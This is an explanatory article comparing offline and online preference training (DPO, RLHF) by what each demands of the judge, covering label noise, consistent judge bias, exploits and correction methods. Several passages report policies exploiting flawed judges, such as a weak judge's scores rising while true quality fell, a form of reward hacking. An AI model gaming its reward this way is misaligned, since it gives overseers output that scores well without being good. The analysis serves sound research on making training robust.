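# What online and offline preference training each demand of the judge that labels them

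## How a judge's labels enter offline and online training

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which responses are better. Developers use it late in building chat assistants, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The judge that supplies these judgments may be a person, a language model with written instructions for comparing answers, or a reward model, which is a network trained on earlier comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The model being trained is called the policy, and training keeps it close to a fixed starting copy called the reference model.

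Every kind of judge makes mistakes, and how those mistakes reach the policy depends on the training arrangement. In offline training, the judge labels a fixed set of response pairs only before training begins. In online training, the judge scores fresh responses from the current policy throughout training. Some developers take a middle course and train in rounds. They sample and label a batch of responses, train on it, and then sample again.

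### One stored pair in offline training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used offline method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. In an example from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks which places to visit in Paris. One response recommends the cathedral of Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and see the French countryside. In offline training, a language model, often a different one from the policy, writes both responses before training begins. The judge compares them once and chooses the first. The dataset stores the request, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not how close the choice was.

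Training then adjusts the probabilities that the policy assigns to these two exact texts. Each gradient step, a small change to the policy's parameters, raises the chosen text's probability relative to the rejected text's, with the reference model as the baseline. The pair gets more weight while the policy ranks the two texts against the label, and less once it firmly ranks them the same way as the label. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the pair starts at half the maximum weight. Training may return to the pair on every pass through the dataset, with thousands of steps on other pairs in between, and it uses the same label each time, even if that label is wrong.

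Meanwhile, the policy's own answers drift. After enough steps, it might answer the Paris question with a four-day itinerary that resembles neither stored response, and the judge never labels that itinerary. Guo and colleagues distinguish two sources of this mismatch: the stored responses may come from another model, and the policy moves further from them as it learns.

### The same request in online training

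In online training, the Paris question has no stored answers. The policy generates two responses, the judge picks one, and a gradient step makes that response more probable relative to the other. When a similar question comes up later, the policy has changed, so the judge compares two new responses.

Guo and colleagues ran this loop with the DPO loss unchanged, which shows that DPO can be an online method. Their policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and their judge was a large version. The judge compared each pair in both orders so that a response's position would not affect the result. At their batch size of 128 requests per step, the judge must compare about 1.5 million pairs in a run of 12,000 steps.

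The older online method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People label stored pairs, and developers fit a reward model to those labels. The reward model then scores the policy's new responses one at a time, while a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Human labels are used much as they are in offline training, but the judge during policy training is the reward model, which has to score new responses after learning from old ones.

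Both online versions contain a feedback loop that offline training lacks. The judge's verdicts change the policy, and the changed policy generates the responses the judge labels next. If the judge scores itineraries too highly, the policy writes more of them, and the judge can repeat the error more often. In offline training, the same error affects only the pairs in the dataset that contain an itinerary.

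Online training has tended to give better policies than offline training. On a summarization task, human raters preferred Guo and colleagues' online DPO model in 64% of comparisons and their offline one in 8%, with ties in the rest. Part of that gap may come from the judge, which also changed. The offline model learned from labels that people had given in advance, while the online model learned from PaLM 2's labels.

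### The objective that both pipelines share

Although the procedures look unlike each other, RLHF and DPO start from one objective. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for a response, $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model and $r(x,y)$ for the judge's score. Training should find the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

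The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason for the penalty that directly concerns the judge: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety in the policy's output.

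This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the cathedral answer and the countryside answer, and the judge scores the cathedral answer one point higher. The best policy then favours the cathedral answer by about 2.7 to 1 with $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$, the value that Guo and colleagues used for DPO.

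Online methods climb towards this solution by trial and scoring. DPO gets there by algebra. Rearranging the solution expresses the score in terms of the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in scores matters there, so the term for the request cancels. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimize directly on pairs of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

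$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

In the Paris example, both routes lead to the same odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead means that the judge picks the cathedral answer in 73% of repeated comparisons. If the dataset contains the pair many times with labels in that proportion, the loss is lowest when the difference inside $\sigma$ equals one. With $\beta=0.1$, that again gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

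*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general statement that, with unlimited comparisons and stored responses that include everything the best policy could write, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the optimum above. The second condition is needed because the loss does not constrain the policy where the stored responses leave gaps. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for RLHF and DPO trained on the same dataset, whatever its size. The two reach the same solution if optimization is perfect and reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences. They also point out that, given this result, it is odd that online methods keep outperforming offline ones in practice, since passing the data through a reward model can only lose information.

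DPO assumes that a judge will sometimes reverse its choice between the same two responses, because it infers the strength of a preference from how often that happens. If the judge always picks the same response, the labels don't show how strong the preference is, and the loss keeps falling as the two responses' probabilities move further apart. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) says that preferences are usually deterministic, and that training on them ignores the KL penalty and overfits the dataset. An online method that uses numerical scores does not have this particular problem, because a finite score still trades off against the penalty.

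Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a newer objection about reference models that strongly favour the worse response. If the reference model makes the countryside answer a thousand times likelier than the cathedral answer, a one-point lead with $\beta=1$ multiplies the cathedral answer's odds by only 2.7. The DPO loss falls, but the policy still recommends the countryside. They conclude that the two methods have different objectives in such cases. That seems too strong for the ideal case, where the formulas above give both methods the same target whichever response the reference model favours. The example is better evidence that this shared optimum can be poor.

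So with the same judge and ideal conditions, offline and online training end at the same policy, but they need the judge to be right on different responses. Offline training needs it to be right on the stored pairs, while online training needs it to be right on whatever the policy writes on its way to the optimum, including kinds of response that nobody had in mind when choosing the judge. When conditions are less than ideal, the origin of the responses can also change the result by itself. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small case in which RLHF and offline DPO end at the same policy, while online DPO, with both responses drawn from the current policy, ends at a better one.

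### Noise, bias and exploits

A judge can make the same kinds of errors as a teacher marking essays. If the teacher is tired and sometimes writes a 6 where she meant an 8, her errors are label noise, because they are unrelated to what the essay contains. If she reliably gives extra marks for length, beyond what the additional pages contribute, she has a judge bias. If she reads only the first and last paragraphs, a student can write those two with care, fill the middle with nonsense and get top marks. The nonsense essay is an exploit, a kind of bad response that the judge scores highly.

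The boundaries are not always sharp. A mild preference for length is a bias when it decides between two decent essays, but it opens the way to an exploit when it lets forty pages of padding beat a good four-page essay. Unlike the other errors, an exploit can go unused. The teacher's habit of skipping the middle does no harm if nobody in the class has written a hollow essay.

Judges of language models are measurably noisy and biased. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from a DPO policy with summaries from an RLHF policy, two people agreed on which was better only 65% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect consistent differences in taste, so the rate of random error can't be read directly from the 65%. The same study found a clear bias in GPT-4, which favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. People preferred the DPO summaries in 58% of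 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred them in 54% when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but in only 47% with a simple prompt, so the bias was large enough to reverse the winner. GPT-4 was evaluating finished policies in this study, but a judge with the same bias could also have supplied training labels.

A consistent preference in the judge can strongly affect the policy trained on its labels. When Guo and colleagues instructed their online judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens (word fragments) to about 40.

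### The claim to be tested

These distinctions suggest that offline training mainly needs unbiased labels, while online training needs a judge that resists exploitation. In offline training, random mistakes should largely cancel over many pairs, but a consistent bias will not, and the judge cannot reward an exploit that appears in no stored pair. In online training, the policy keeps producing new responses and moves towards whatever scores well. Research on DPO often treats noisy labels separately from the choice between offline and online training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, classifies the former under data strategy and the latter under learning framework.

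An NVIDIA experiment suggests that the benefit of online training depends on the quality of the judge. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated one strong reward model as the definition of true quality. When that model supplied the training verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat its starting point in 70% of comparisons after offline training and in 79% after online training with the same type of loss. They then trained a weaker judge on the preference dataset and used it to supply the rewards for online training, keeping the strong model only as a gold judge to evaluate the results. The win rate fell to 57% according to the gold judge, and to 53% for a 70-billion-parameter policy, barely better than no training. During training, the weaker judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's fell.

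Conclusions about offline training are harder to draw from these results because every offline policy in the comparison learned from the strong model's own labels, not the weaker judge's. The comparison does roughly match the choice facing a developer who has a set of human labels and no other judge, and who can either use the labels directly or train a reward model on them. Sun and colleagues conclude that offline methods can be competitive in that position. But testing whether offline training tolerates a flawed judge better than online training would require using the same flawed judge in both pipelines.

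## Random errors and consistent bias in a fixed set of labels

In offline training, the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors weaken the preferences the policy learns but don't reverse them. A consistent bias teaches the policy an extra preference, and DPO can magnify it many times over.

### Random flips shrink a preference

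Suppose careful readers would prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and 20% of the judge's labels flip at random. Out of every 100 comparisons, the better response keeps 72 of its 90 wins and gains 2 from its 10 losses, so it appears to win 74%. The DPO loss uses the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of wins divided by losses), which fall from 2.20 to 1.05. They remain positive, so training still raises the better response's probability relative to the other's.

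The same holds for any flip rate below one half. If the true preference is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the labels show a preference $\tilde p$ that satisfies

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Random label flips pull every preference towards an even split, and they weaken strong preferences the most. At a 20% flip rate, a true 99% preference appears as 79%, and its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 1.35. A true 60% preference appears as 56%, and its log-odds fall only from 0.41 to 0.24. The effect resembles training with a larger $\beta$, in that the policy moves in the right directions but not as far.

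Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the cancelling has to happen across similar pairs, and that takes data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error of a policy trained with a noise-corrected loss (explained below) by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ the number of policy parameters. Their proof covers a simplified class of policies. To keep the bound where it would be with clean labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

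### A consistent bias adds a preference

Suppose a judge makes no random errors but adds 0.4 to the log-odds of any response with bullet points. Between two equally good responses, one bulleted and one plain, it picks the bulleted one 60% of the time. The DPO optimum divides the log-odds by $\beta$ before turning them into probabilities, so with $\beta=0.1$, the bias multiplies the odds of the bulleted response over the plain one by $\exp(4)$, or about 55. With $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies them by about 2.2. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the policy learns more from the labels also makes it learn more of the bias. Both figures describe the optimum, and a short training run may stop well before reaching it.

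Collecting more labels from the same judge does not correct this bias, because it runs in the same direction in every pair and so does not average out. The extra labels only make the estimate of the judge's 60% preference more precise, which brings the policy closer to the 55-fold distortion.

The bias also reverses which response is preferred on close pairs, which random flips cannot do on average. If readers would pick the plain response 55% of the time, the judge picks it only 45% of the time. If readers would pick it 90% of the time, the judge still picks it 86% of the time. Testing the judge's accuracy on clear-cut pairs would therefore reveal little of the problem, although the extra 0.4 is in those labels too.

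When both responses have bullet points, or neither does, the bias does no direct harm, because the loss depends only on the difference between the responses' scores. But these pairs don't correct a preference for bullet points that the policy learns from other pairs, and the policy can apply that preference to any request.

The training gradient shows the same contrast. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, define the gradient bias that flips cause as the gradient on noisy labels minus the gradient on clean ones. For the DPO loss, their definition simplifies to

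$$B=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(z)\,\nabla h(z)\big].$$

Here $\eta(z)$ is the probability that the label on pair $z$ flips, and $h(z)$ measures how far training has raised the truly better response above the worse one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so $B$ pushes the policy back towards the worse responses. If the flip rate is the same for every pair, this push directly opposes the average direction in which clean labels would move the policy. At a uniform rate of 20%, the first training step is 60% as large as it would be with clean labels. If labels flip mainly when the better response is plain and the worse one uses bullet points, $B$ also pushes the policy towards bullet points.

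### Correcting the loss for noise

When the flip rate is known, a change to the loss can undo the shrinkage. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair stored with $y_w$ as the chosen response. The noise-corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon(y_w,y_l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

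The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss that the reversed label would give. A true label stays the same with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the two cases, the terms for the reversed label cancel, and the coefficient on the loss for the true label is $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals one. So the average corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. In the worked example, the correction moves the target from 1.05 back to 2.20.

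An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it and omits the division. With the same 20% setting, it lowers the target further, from 1.05 to 0.59. This weakens the preference the policy learns from every label, which can limit overfitting but does not recover the original preference.

The correction assumes that every label flips with the same known probability, below one half. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune this probability by cross-validation. The formula ignores the content of the responses, so it treats a preference for bullet points the same way as a preference for correct answers. It can also restore a bias that noise had partly hidden. If 20% of the biased judge's labels also flip at random, its apparent preference for bullet points falls from 0.4 to 0.24, and the distortion at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 55-fold to 11-fold. The corrected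 loss returns the preference to 0.4 and the distortion to 55-fold.

A simulation by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, shows this limit. They fitted simple linear preference models to data in which they had flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Under random flips, the correction made the strength of the learned preference more accurate, cutting the average relative error from 0.632 to 0.406. It did not improve the direction, as the angle between the learned and true preferences stayed at 0.383. Under feature-dependent flips, the angle was larger and the correction again did not reduce it (0.591 with plain DPO and 0.592 with the correction).

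Their own method gives each comparison a reliability weight, which falls when the fitted model contradicts the label. It reduced the angle under feature-dependent flips only to 0.566. The small gain is unsurprising because the first fit uses the labels as they stand. If that fit has already absorbed a bias, the labels that contradict it may be the correct ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability vary with the pair, so it can represent a bias. But as Luo and colleagues point out, the estimates are reliable only if the model of flip probabilities is correct. In the bullet-point example, that model would have to include formatting.

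### Training against the worst plausible labels

Distributionally robust variants of DPO minimize the loss under the least favourable data within a set distance of the observed data, and do not need a known flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced an early version called Dr. DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that such methods can be too cautious when they also guard against changes in the requests and responses, because the model is then trained to handle text that hardly ever occurs. Their version, DPO-PRO, guards only against errors in the preferences.

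DPO-PRO starts from the judge's estimated probability $q$ that one response is better. If the policy already leans the same way as the judge, training replaces $q$ with $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. Kim and colleagues show that this amounts to a penalty on confidence that is heaviest where the judge is unsure. With $\rho=0.01$, the judge's 60% preference for bullet points becomes 55%, and its log-odds fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The method therefore softens a bias, but it softens a justified 60% preference by the same amount because it cannot distinguish the two.

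The method also needs more than a single yes-or-no label, because when $q$ is 0 or 1 the adjustment is zero and the loss is plain DPO. A developer can estimate $q$ by averaging several people's votes, asking a judge repeatedly, or using the probabilities a language model assigns to each verdict.

Kim and colleagues say that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the noise in preferences. This is compatible with the cancelling described above, which applies to independent errors, because the causes they list include subjective taste and the errors of model judges, and these can be consistent. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which random errors and consistent bias are hard to separate. A language model has to judge which of two scoring rules would better direct a limited number of calls to mothers in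 a health programme, given an instruction such as favouring older people. The right answer depends on what each rule would cause over many weeks, so the judge is partly guessing, and it may guess the same way each time.

### How much random noise offline training survives

Theory suggests that the effect of random label flips depends on how distinct the preferences are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat each request as a point in the policy's internal representation space, where requests that call for opposite answers cluster around different directions. Im and Li prove that when the clusters are tight and far apart, and the dataset is large enough, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches 50%. When the clusters overlap, the error rises sooner, and the number of samples needed grows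 at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, on two of Anthropic's datasets of statements about model behaviour, follow this pattern. The model's representations of the two sides were farther apart on the dataset about willingness to make acausal trades than on the one about a desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy withstood more flipped labels on the first dataset. An instruction-tuned version separated the sides more widely and withstood more noise than a smaller model. The experiments tested only whether the policy ranked the preferred answer first, so they provide little evidence about the quality of long responses.

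Im and Li also expect their result to hold when the flip probability varies between pairs, with the average rate replacing $\varepsilon$. This seems doubtful when the probability depends on a feature the policy can learn. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, feature-dependent flips at the same average rates produced a much larger error in direction.

Random label errors measurably worsen generated text at ordinary dataset sizes. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They used a separate reward model to compare each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the flips did no harm.

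| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The noise-corrected loss recovered only part of the drop, even though the experimenters gave it the true flip rate. The reliability weights did much better, but probably not because they identified the flipped labels. They flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and half or more of the pairs they flagged were sound. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes some of the reversed label into every pair. Its average win rate was almost identical to that of the reliability weights, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when the data had no flipped labels. Much of their benefit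 may come from preventing the policy from becoming too confident about doubtful pairs in general.

Single labels also limit how accurately flips can be detected. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a test that uses the true preferences must misclassify it with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the pair's true log-odds. This error rate is 10% for a pair that readers would split 90 to 10, and 40% for one they would split 60 to 40.

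Noise also hurt training in other experiments, but results for the remedies differ. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that on a safety dataset with up to 30% random flips, conservative and noise-corrected DPO both slowed the decline, and Dr. DPO did best among the existing methods. In the Qwen experiment, conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, so its value seems to depend on the data and settings.

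Nearly all of this work flips labels at random, which is the easier problem. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that depend on length and create a preference for shorter responses, using the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and dataset as for random flips. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change in the policy could reverse, and it ranked test pairs more accurately than earlier noise-robust methods under both kinds of flip. So a method can sometimes limit the damage from a bias without being told what the bias is, at least when experimenters created the bias by flipping otherwise sound labels.

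### Checks that a fixed dataset allows

Bias is easier to deal with in offline training because the labels don't change, so a developer can examine and repair them and needs to make each check only once. Relabelling every pair in the Qwen experiment would take fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a small fraction of the number needed for the online run by Guo and colleagues.

The simplest check is to show the judge each pair in both orders. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how often judges changed a correct verdict when the worse response came first. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 52.8%. A developer can drop the pairs on which the two verdicts differ, or record them as ties. This removes the effect of position but not the preference for bullet points, because a response has the same bullet points in either order.

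If a bias concerns a feature of the responses themselves, such as length, the developer can use pairs that are similar in that feature. A preference for length then has little effect on the labels. Zhou and colleagues use a loose form of this matching when they test for biases other than length, keeping only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one. Matching discards data, and it also removes any valid evidence of when a longer answer is better.

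A second judge helps against errors that the two judges make independently. If each is wrong on a random 20% of pairs, they agree on 68% of pairs, and only about 6% of those shared verdicts are wrong. But keeping only the pairs on which they agree amplifies any bias they share. Suppose both judges add 0.4 to the log-odds for bullet points and otherwise decide independently. When two responses are equally good and the judges agree, the bulleted one wins 69% of the time instead of 60%. Filtering therefore doubles the log-odds to 0.8, and at $\beta=0.1$ the distortion grows from 55-fold to about 3,000-fold. Filtering also doubles the log-odds of genuine preferences, so a developer who filters by agreement should probably raise $\beta$.

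Agreement rates can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check generated training pairs, and it rejected 11.9% of them. A model from another family repeated the check and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4o was not biased towards its own work. But if the second model also rejected about 12%, the two would have agreed on 79% by chance.

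People can provide a more independent check if they label pairs that differ in the feature the judge may favor. For example, people and the judge might both label 400 pairs of similar quality in which exactly one response has bullet points. If people choose the bulleted response in 50% of the pairs and the judge chooses it in 60%, the gap is nearly three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a bias. A random sample of 400 pairs would give much weaker evidence. If only one pair in ten differs in formatting, the sample includes about 40 useful pairs, and the same gap is less than one standard error.

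*DeDPO* (2026) illustrates why some trusted labels are necessary. It trains image generators on preferences from a vision-language model and finds that this judge differs systematically from people, so methods for handling randomly flipped labels do not fit the problem. The researchers found the patterns by reading the requests on which the model and the people disagreed. The paper argues that correcting a bias requires information about the preferences the developer wants.

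### Training the judge to ignore known biases

A developer can also replace the judge with a less biased one and relabel the dataset. Zhou and colleagues built the JudgeBiasBench benchmark for this purpose. It covers 12 biases, including length, citations, confident tone, flattery, attractive formatting, position, and cues about gender and race. For most of the style biases, a language model rewrites a pair so that the worse response gains the feature the bias favors and the better one loses it. The benchmark then records how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong.

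Across 18 judges, that share ran from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. These are older models, so the figures are better evidence of how much judges vary than of how well the best current ones perform. Ordinary accuracy did not predict the share well. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but the rewriting overturned 11.4% of one's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. The first would be the safer choice for offline training.

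Even the 11.4% may overstate that model's bias, because some of its changed verdicts may reflect general instability. The rewriting turned 288 of its verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, and the difference was not statistically significant.

To reduce the biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that contained subtle errors and displayed a chosen biasing feature. They then trained judges to reject these responses. For a Qwen2.5-7B judge that writes out its verdict, the share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the biased examples reduced it only to 20.7%. For a scoring model built on the same base, the share was 33.3% with conventional training and 12.2% with the new method. The effect on general accuracy was mixed. The scoring model's accuracy on the original pairs fell from 77.0% to 75.5%, and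 its agreement with JudgeBench, a test of harder judgments, fell from 60.9% to 58.3%. Its result on the RewardBench benchmark rose slightly.

After the training, the scoring model was right on 80.5% of the rewritten pairs but only 75.5% of the originals, so adding a misleading feature to the worse response made the pairs easier to judge. Most of these features had appeared on bad responses in the training examples, and the scoring model may have learned to treat them as evidence of a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some pairs easier in other ways. Testing pairs with the feature on the better response would help distinguish between these explanations. If the scoring model does now penalize citations or formatting, its labels would train a policy to avoid them even where they are useful.

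The training and the benchmark also use the same list of biases. The large drop therefore shows that a developer can train a judge to resist a bias that someone has described and illustrated, but not that the judge would resist one outside that list.

### Spending labels where the judge is unreliable

Human labels are scarce, so it makes sense to use them on the pairs where the judge is least trustworthy. The closest measured evidence comes from Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, they use a separate human sample to help estimate the judge's bias, and then choose which pairs the judge should label, rather than sending the doubtful pairs to people.

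Their method models the judge's log-odds as the human preference plus a deviation. In the bullet-point example, the deviation is 0.4 whenever only one response has bullets. If the better response in every selected pair were also the bulleted one, it would be impossible to tell from the judge's labels how much of its preference came from quality. The method therefore favours pairs that still provide information about human preferences after the model accounts for the judge's deviation, and it prioritises the preferences that would most affect the policy.

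Du and colleagues tested this on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They used 17 judges, with budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Their main measure was the loss from acting on the learned preferences instead of preferences fitted to a larger set of human votes. The method's loss was 29.1% lower than that of a matched method that ignored the judge's deviation when choosing pairs, and 59% lower than with random choice. Its accuracy at predicting human choices (58.27%) was almost the same as that of the matched method (58.21%) and random choice (58.22%).

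The gain in the main measure is therefore real but narrow, and the experiment did not include training a language model on the results. The method also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which did not count towards the budgets. In a simulation with fewer past comparisons than new ones, the method did worse than the simpler alternative because its estimate of the judge's bias was too inaccurate to guide the selection.

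Choosing pairs can also create a bias that an earlier check would have missed. Suppose a judge overrates bullet points in short answers and underrates them equally in long ones. On a balanced sample, the errors cancel and the judge looks fair. If the developer then labels mostly short answers because they seem more informative, the errors no longer cancel. Du and colleagues prove this result in general, and it applies to any rule that changes the mix of pairs, including keeping the best-scored of many candidates. An audit of a fixed dataset should therefore sample from the pairs that training will use, after filtering and selection.

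### Biases that nobody thought to test

Most of these checks, such as matching pairs on length or examining a targeted sample, require somebody to suspect a particular feature first. A general check against human labels doesn't, but it can easily miss a bias that affects few pairs. If one pair in ten differs in formatting and the judge's bias changes its verdict in a tenth of those, only 1% of all labels change. Those changes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements, but the policy could still learn the preference from them. Human checks also fail when people share the bias, as they may with confident or flattering answers.

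Reading through disagreements, as in *DeDPO*, works better for finding an unexpected pattern than measuring a list of known ones. DPO also magnifies bias, which can help reveal it after a trial run. A 60% preference for bullet points is hard to notice in the labels, but it becomes obvious when the trained policy uses them in most of its answers and the reference model rarely did. Because the dataset still exists, the developer can relabel the pairs that differ in formatting and train again from the reference model.

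## How the choice of response pairs limits offline training

Offline training could produce a weaker policy than online training with a worse judge, even if the stored labels had no bias. The labels cover only the responses in the dataset, which may not include the ones whose labels would most improve the policy.

### Offline training with the gold judge's own labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an experiment at Google DeepMind that gave offline training the better judge. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" judge on human preferences and treated its judgments as correct. They used it to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons, and then trained a 770-million-parameter policy offline on the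 relabelled pairs. For online training, they fitted a second judge to the same pairs and used it to compare the policy's new responses. This judge, also with 770 million parameters, was an imperfect copy of the gold judge.

Both pipelines used IPO, a loss related to DPO that pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

A policy that trains for longer usually moves further from the reference model, so comparing only the final policies could favour the method whose policy ended at a better distance. Tang and colleagues instead saved policies throughout training and compared those with similar KL divergence from the reference model. The gold judge compared each policy's answers to 2,048 requests with those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online with the same judge. At the same KL divergence, online policies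 generally won more often, and the best online policy did better than the best offline policy on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The tuning favoured offline training, which was tried with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used a single configuration.

With both methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. In online training, quality fell partly because the learned judge became less accurate as the policy's responses changed. Judge error can't explain the fall in offline training, where every label was correct by the experiment's own standard. This is strong evidence that unbiased labels are not enough to prevent the decline.

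### Replaying the online run's pairs

A wider variety of responses explains at most part of online training's advantage. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the learned judge's labels, and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts from the same place and makes the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the responses and labels were identical. The shuffled data came close to matching online training only on the chatbot comparisons.

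This test keeps the judge's errors the same, so the loss of quality must come from when the policy sees each pair. A pair from late in the run might compare two good summaries that the policy would almost never write early in training. Learning which is better does little to improve the summaries it does write. The pairs don't have to match the policy's current output exactly, as a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

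Raising the quality of the stored responses did not help either. When the researchers generated both responses in each pair with the finished online policy and had the gold judge label them, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairing responses from an early and a late stage of the online run also worked poorly, despite the larger difference in quality. Results were better when at least one response came from the starting model. For offline training, it seems to matter more that the responses are close to what the policy already writes than that they are good.

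A trained policy can also be used to rank a pair of responses, by comparing how much training has raised each one's probability relative to the reference model. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly this way, compared with slightly under 50% for the online policies, even though the online policies wrote better responses. The probability of the chosen responses fell during training, most sharply in the offline runs. An offline policy can reduce its loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

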